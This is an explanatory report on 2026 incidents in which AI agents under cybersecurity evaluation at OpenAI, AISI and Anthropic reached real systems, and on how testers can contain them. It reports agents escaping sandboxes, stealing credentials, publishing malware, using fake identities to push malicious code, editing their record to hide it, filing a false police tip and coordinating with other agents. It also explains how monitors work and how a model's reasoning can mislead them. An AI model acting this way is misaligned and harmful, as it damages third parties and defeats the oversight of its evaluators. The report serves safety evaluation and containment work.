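In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

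The actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through a network that hides the origin of traffic. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. They later worked with GitHub, the site that hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted.

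AISI's investigation has found no resulting real-world harm. But the institute acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

Mythos 5 acted outside the test in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), compared with 1 of 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are a poor guide to how often each model would act outside a test elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages inviting others working on the same challenge to collaborate, and later agents reused its accounts.

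### Anthropic's two sets of incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained access to the systems of three real organisations.

Irregular built the environments for these tests. The prompts described everything as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic had left the machines connected. In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude took passwords and keys from the real company and gained access to several hundred rows of its data. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems during the roughly one hour it was available. The two victims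 Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described other cases, which the company considers much less severe. Claude had used a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and got around restrictions on data that required payment or permission. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency.

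In one case, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police first heard of it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days later.

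Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Haiku 4.5 was neither a leading model nor taking a hacking test, so a rule limited to powerful models in cyber evaluations would not have covered it.

### What went wrong in each case

| Case | Route to real systems | What the models had been told | How long before the tester noticed |
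|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | A shared internal service that linked the sandbox to the internet | Use only the intended flaw | 11 days after agents regained internet access |
| AISI, July | Internet access that AISI had allowed | Nothing about leaving real people alone | Up to 3 days |
| Anthropic's tests with Irregular | A misconfigured environment | There is no internet access (false) | About 7 months in the longest case |
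| Anthropic's police website case | Live websites used in the task | Make up and perform example tasks | Not published |

OpenAI's monitoring raised alarms in June and early July, but responders treated the early alerts as contained problems. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Anthropic found its cases with Irregular only by reviewing old records.

Faulty tasks also contributed to these incidents. In several of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude couldn't reach its simulated target, so it scanned about 9,000 others. But some of AISI's agents went beyond the scope even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so fixing faulty tasks should make such incidents rarer but not eliminate them.

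AISI also admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

Risk also grows with the number of runs. Anthropic's first search found incidents in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, 20,000 independent runs would have about a 57% chance of at least one incident, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests. The real risk at OpenAI was higher, because one agent's discovery could spread to hundreds of others.

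### Whether a model will stop by itself

Anthropic's July report offered some hope that models would solve part of this problem themselves. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models involved, kept attacking after recognising that its target was real. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Mythos 5 reasoned that its attack would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026.

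Later tests, which Anthropic reported in September, were less encouraging. Researchers altered the record of Mythos 5's run to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. It still attacked, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic had said the July cases were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training, but it now described Claude's actions as misaligned.

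AISI rebuilt its own incident in simulation to study the behaviour without involving real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

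These results weaken the case for dismissing an attack in a test on the grounds that the model had written that nothing was real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such attacks as important evidence of a problem, since the model may write the same about real targets.

It is also unclear whether newer models are safer. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but differ on why newer models behaved better. The reason could be better training or greater awareness of being tested. If it is awareness, the improvement might disappear in real use.

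### Before a test starts

Evaluators should first ask whether the test needs a network connection. AISI used to allow internet access by default in its cyber tests, but now requires someone to justify it. An agent without a connection can't write to a software maintainer or submit a police tip.

Cutting off internet access makes a test less realistic. Human attackers use the internet to download tools, read documentation and look up their targets, so a disconnected model may fail at something it could do for a criminal who gave it access. Evaluators can restore some of the realism by supplying tools in advance or offering stored copies of web pages. OpenAI now bars all direct or indirect internet access in its high-risk tests and allows only a cached service when a task requires it. Such a service has to be strictly read-only, because agents may otherwise use it to act on outside sites. In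 May, agents used an earlier version of OpenAI's service to create a project on Hugging Face.

Tests should also be isolated by more than one barrier. OpenAI's sandbox had no direct internet connection, but every agent could reach a shared internal service that could reach the outside. OpenAI is now putting high-risk code inside separate virtual machines with two independent layers of network controls. It also restricts or replaces the supporting services. These changes take engineering time and make research less convenient, since shared services save people work.

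Evaluators also need to isolate agents from one another. METR found that agents working together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. An evaluator testing what a group of agents can do should give them a communication channel that it controls and can read. When testing agents individually, isolation also makes the scores easier to interpret, because each score reflects a single agent's work.

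The instructions should be true and should state which systems the agent may touch. AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, because it was not clear that earlier models needed this instruction. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have prevented its July incidents. Its prompts made things worse by wrongly telling Claude it had no internet access, which gave the model a reason to treat real companies as part of the simulation.

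Clear limits are easy to set, but OpenAI's agents ignored theirs. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI replaced its bare research set-up with the instructions and software from its Codex product. OpenAI changed several things at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much the written limits contributed. Limits can also lower the measured ability, because an obedient model may avoid a method that a criminal would use.

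Evaluators should also confirm that someone can solve the task by the intended route, and AISI is adding such checks. For benchmarks of known flaws, this might mean removing any task that no expert or model has validly solved, although that would also remove some tasks that are solvable but very hard.

This step is difficult for FrontierCyber and Zero Energy, which have no planned solution. In such tests, evaluators could instead accept an agent's report that it is stuck as a legitimate way to end the run. A shorter time limit would also help, because OpenAI found that agents became more likely to join the message board the longer they worked. But with a short limit, evaluators would have missed GPT-6.2 Astra's success on Zero Energy, so those who need long runs have to rely more on isolation and monitoring.

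### While the test is running

Someone must be able to monitor the agents and stop them. OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which reads the models' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

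An hour is a long time for agents that work this fast. In July, an agent posted live keys for the others to use 26 minutes after data first leaked from Hugging Face's systems. The monitor therefore has to catch earlier signs, such as an agent probing its sandbox, and staff have to act on them.

Automatic blocking is faster. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person.

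This kind of monitor will sometimes raise false alarms, because a hacking test consists of the behaviour that a security system normally flags. Each false alarm ends a run that might have succeeded. The evaluator should report these runs separately, because recording them as failures makes the model look less capable than it is.

A model's reasoning can also mislead monitors that read it. If the model writes that its targets are simulated, a monitor might treat an attack as part of the exercise. The monitor should instead check each action's destination against a list of permitted systems, which doesn't depend on the model's judgment of what is real.

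### After something goes wrong

The people whose systems the agents reached need to know quickly so they can replace stolen keys and look for damage. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and Anthropic contacted its July victims three days after identifying the incidents. The Philadelphia police waited much longer to be told. An early warning may be wrong, and it exposes the tester to embarrassment and perhaps legal claims, but a victim that hasn't noticed the intrusion can't protect itself.

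Public disclosure helps people beyond the victims. Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI's announcement and found incidents that had gone unnoticed since the spring. AISI published its report within about a week of discovering its own incident. Too much detail could give attackers ideas or reveal which organisations are vulnerable, so Anthropic withheld names and some specifics in October. Companies can also leave out facts that others could learn from. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it had given its agents.

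Repairs can take up a lot of a developer's research time. Anthropic paused some training and moved staff to security work, and each team had to meet security conditions before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

Experts disagree about how far security work can go. AISI (2026) wrote in its October follow-up that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) quotes researchers who warn that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. AISI's principle is the right standard for designing a test, since nobody yet knows how a new model will behave. But OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws, and developers can't promise that their next sandbox has none. Developers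 therefore also have to train models to respect limits, and be prepared to postpone a test if they don't trust its environment.

The last step is to bring in outside reviewers, who can check whether the developer's explanation fits the records. Preparing for a review can also reveal incidents, as when Anthropic found its fourth while gathering transcripts for METR. METR had documented 44 incidents when it called for independent investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

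METR had much less than that at OpenAI. Its team spent six days on site and examined mainly the week from 7 to 13 July. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its planned repairs from the review, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000. It acknowledges that, while drafting, it worried its review could discourage other companies from inviting one, but it stands by its conclusions. The team also could not question the research model that had led the attack, because OpenAI had locked it away. This was a sensible precaution, but it made it harder to find out why the model had behaved as it did.
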